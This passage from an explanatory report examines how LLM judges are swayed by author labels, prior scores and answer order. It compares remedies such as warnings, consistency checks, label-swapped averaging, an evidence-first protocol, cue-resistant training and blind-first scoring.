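The warning made the penalty even across prior scores. It roughly halved the loss after a very low prior score but created a loss after a prior score of 3.9, which had hardly affected the judge before. A tester who checked only whether the judge's scores rose with the prior score would have wrongly concluded that the warning removed the bias. These results come from one model and one summary, so another judge might respond differently.

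### Warnings on messages with known answers

The warning did better on the 441 marketing messages, where GPT-4.1 had to pick a category and people had recorded the right one. This table shows how many messages it got right with the suggested label hidden and with a wrong label shown:

| Prompt | Classifier had been wrong (222): hidden | Shown | Classifier had been right (219): hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
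| Ordinary | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step by step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

On the 219 messages in the last two columns, the warning removed the whole estimated loss, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. With the warning, seven of 163 correct verdicts still changed to the suggested wrong label, compared with 17 of 167 under the ordinary prompt. The seven were offset by other messages that GPT-4.1 had previously got wrong and now got right. Some of these changes may be chance, because the researchers didn't report how often verdicts changed when they simply asked again.

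On the other 222 messages, the warning only reduced the number of correct verdicts lost, from 23 to 16. The model did about as well with the warning and the wrong label as it did with the ordinary prompt and no label. For each of the three prompts, hiding the label worked at least as well as showing it.

Other evidence suggests that instructions are unreliable. Every prompt in the CALM rerun by Lukassen and colleagues told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. All eight decision models still had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. The five LLM judges from 2026 had almost no position bias, but they all penalised the better answer when it contained padding. The rerun didn't include a prompt without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped.

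More basically, a warning to ignore metadata wastes any useful information in it, and deleting the metadata is safer if it is worthless. A more targeted instruction could ask the judge to weigh the metadata critically. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a prompt with advice such as "Don't just trust something because an expert said it", and a set of five worked examples for each bias. But Pradhan and Goley found that prompts to check statistics mostly made models doubt good evidence along with bad.

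### A consistency check in numbers

A developer who keeps the metadata should at least measure its effect on verdicts. In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as coming from a famous laboratory and the other from an unknown one. The tester runs each prompt twice unchanged, then a third time with the labels swapped and the answers in the same order. Repeating the prompt changes 10 verdicts, and swapping the labels changes 24.

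excess = 24/200 − 10/200 = 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points

With only 200 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points if no pair changed both times. The labels probably have some effect, but the result is unclear by the 5-point rule from the CALM rerun. With 2,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would be about 5.2 to 8.8 points, which would count as a bias.

Repeating the prompts matters most when the tester compares different judges. If we count only how many verdicts stay the same when a cue is added, the median decision model in the CALM rerun looks more robust than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests. If we instead measure the excess, meaning the changes beyond those expected by chance, it is more robust in only three. The decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, so the first count hides how often they react to cues.

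The developer can also have a person review the 24 pairs whose verdicts changed with the labels. Some will have changed by chance, but those are probably close calls that deserve a second look anyway.

However, the other 176 verdicts may still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass this test perfectly. In the CALM rerun, the decision model Kev 4B gave the same verdict every time on 439 repeated prompts but picked the better answer only 65% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated only 91% of its verdicts but picked the better answer 72% of the time. A consistency check only compares a judge's verdicts with each other, so the developer also needs some items with known answers.

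### Averaging over swapped labels

A developer can try to cancel the effect of a label as well as measure it. The judge scores each paper once with each label, and the software averages the scores. Suppose a famous affiliation adds 0.4 points and an unknown one takes off 0.2. A paper that would get 6.0 without a label then gets 6.4 and 5.8, for an average of 6.1. Its real affiliation no longer affects its score, because the judge sees every paper with both labels.

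The average still includes the 0.1-point shift that comes from having labels at all. This shift doesn't change a ranking, but it can change whether an item passes a fixed cutoff. It can be much larger than 0.1 points. In the GPT-4.1 experiment above, the average over four prior scores is 3.82, which is 0.43 points below the score without the note.

Averaging also fails to cancel effects that depend on the text. Suppose a second paper is just as good as the first, but the same labels add 0.1 and take off 0.5. Its average is 5.8, so the two papers end up 0.3 points apart. Popov's filename tests showed effects that varied by document in this way. Averaging does not remove clues inside the work or correct a judge that misreads it.

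Removing a bias may therefore barely improve accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues tested the equivalent remedy for position bias, in which a decision model judges each pair of answers in both orders and the software averages the two probabilities. This cancels position bias because each answer comes first once. The changes in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant.

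Checking more cues costs more. Judging each pair with two labellings and in two orders takes four judgments. At the prices in the CALM rerun, this would raise the cost of 1,000 comparisons from about $7 to $29 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 4.5 to 18 cents with the decision model Jev. Averaging a paper's score over ten possible universities would take ten judgments.

Averaging scores across different author labels gives the developer a score that uses no information about the real author, but removing the label would achieve this with one call. Averaging makes more sense when a blank field is itself a cue. Popov found that files without an informative name often scored lower than files that named either a person or an AI, and suggests scrambling the metadata before the judge sees it. Averaging over several models and runs can also remove some of the bias, but not bias that the models share.

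### Evidence before preference

Another approach is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it chooses. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge compares two summaries in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
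2. It scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only these notes, which it may no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking from the notes.

Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries with this protocol, with a prompt that asked for a direct verdict, and with a prompt that listed the four criteria. In the main tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. The labels credited one to a language model and the other to older summarising software. The researchers also swapped these labels, replaced them with credible-looking but meaningless badges, or left them out. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, as the number of times it chose candidate 1, chose candidate 2 or called a tie:

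| Labels | Direct verdict | Listed criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Original | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Swapped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Meaningless badges | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Labels hardly affected the verdicts of Gemma or the other four judges under Proof-Before-Preference, but this is mostly because the judges called so many ties. Those ties were reasonable, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Still, a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly resistant to labels. To establish that the protocol is useful, the researchers would also have to show that it can still find the better summary when there is one.

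The researchers conclude that listing criteria often makes judges more susceptible to labels than asking for a direct verdict does. Adding the original labels raised the rate at which Gemma chose candidate 1 by 58 percentage points with the criteria and by 46 without them. However, Gemma already chose candidate 1 54% of the time under the direct prompt before the labels were added, so 46 points was the largest rise possible.

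Gemma's direct verdicts also favoured candidate 1 in 80% of cases after the labels were swapped, when a judge that followed the labels should have switched to candidate 2. Averaging over the two labellings would have given candidate 1 a 90% share, compared with 54% without labels, so it would have left most of this distortion in place.

In a final test, the judges first gave a verdict with swapped labels and then saw the original ones. They changed 76 to 85% of their direct verdicts, 76 to 82% of those with listed criteria, and 5 to 22% of those under Proof-Before-Preference. The test did not compare them with judges that simply reconsidered, and reconsidering alone accounted for most of the convergence in Shu's panel experiment.

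The protocol also leaves the labels visible while the judge writes its notes. A label could therefore influence which passages the judge quotes, and locking the notes would then preserve the bias.

### Training judges to resist cues

Retraining might weaken a bias at its source. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with tempting features, such as an authoritative citation or a very confident tone. They also added examples with false claims about majority opinion. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the better answer. These are the percentages on their test of twelve biases:

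| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Correct verdicts that became wrong with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Trained with cues as well | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The judge in the last row was five points more accurate with cues than without them. If it had learned to ignore cues, its accuracy would be about the same either way. The answers that GPT-4o wrote for training were always wrong, and the test also puts cues on worse answers, so the judge may have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a bad answer. It might then reject a good answer for having a citation. Training with cues also lowered the judge's results on four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points compared with training on ordinary pairs.

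*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring that the cue not predict the reward during training. If a claimed majority supports the right answer as often as the wrong one, the model gains nothing by following or opposing it. The researchers train the model only on claimed majorities, then test whether its resistance carries over to authority claims, distractions and the order of the answers.

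The same principle could apply to author labels. Each pair of papers would appear once with each labelling, and the correct verdict would be the same both times. Nobody appears to have published such a test on author names or institutions. A judge trained this way would also learn to ignore labels, even where real labels contain useful information.

### Judging blind first

If some context is useful, the developer can let the judge see it after it has assessed the work. Guerra and colleagues suggest that future judges could rate an answer blind and then report whether the other agents' discussion changes the rating. They only propose this, and nobody appears to have tested the full procedure. It could work as follows:

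1. The judge receives the work, the task and the rubric without metadata, and gives a merit score with reasons.
2. The software stores that score.
3. The judge receives selected context, such as a declared conflict of interest or an earlier review.
4. The judge keeps or changes its score. If it changes the score, it has to name the item that prompted the change and the part of the work it now sees differently.
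5. The software stores the second score alongside the first.

For example, a judge gives a report on a drug trial 7 out of 10. It then learns that the manufacturer paid for the trial, rereads the results, and notices that the report leaves out one of the outcomes listed in the trial's plan. It lowers the score to 5 and cites the missing outcome, which anyone can check. Neither the manufacturer's funding nor an author's job at Stanford would be a good enough reason by itself to change the score.

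ACL Rolling Review has to trust human reviewers to form a first impression before they search, but software can ensure that an AI judge does the same by leaving the context out of the first prompt.

The blind score could itself become an anchor, since the judge sees it when reconsidering. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test the effect of a judge's own earlier score, but the developer can measure it by giving the same work and context to the judge in a fresh session, without the blind score.

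Simply asking a judge to reconsider changes verdicts, so the developer also needs a control group that reconsiders without new information. With both controls, each paper requires four calls instead of one.

The required reasons are a weak safeguard, because judges often don't mention the labels that sway them. The stored scores are more informative. If famous authors' scores rise by 0.3 points on average after the reveal and unknown authors' scores fall by 0.2, the developer should investigate, even if every stated reason is about methods.

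The developer also has to decide in advance which score counts. If the second score is always the final one, the procedure records the influence of metadata without limiting it. A conference could instead rank papers by their blind scores and have a person look at any paper whose score changes by more than a set amount.

Keeping both scores would also provide the missing test with true metadata. If the second score is no more accurate than the first, the conference can stop revealing the context.
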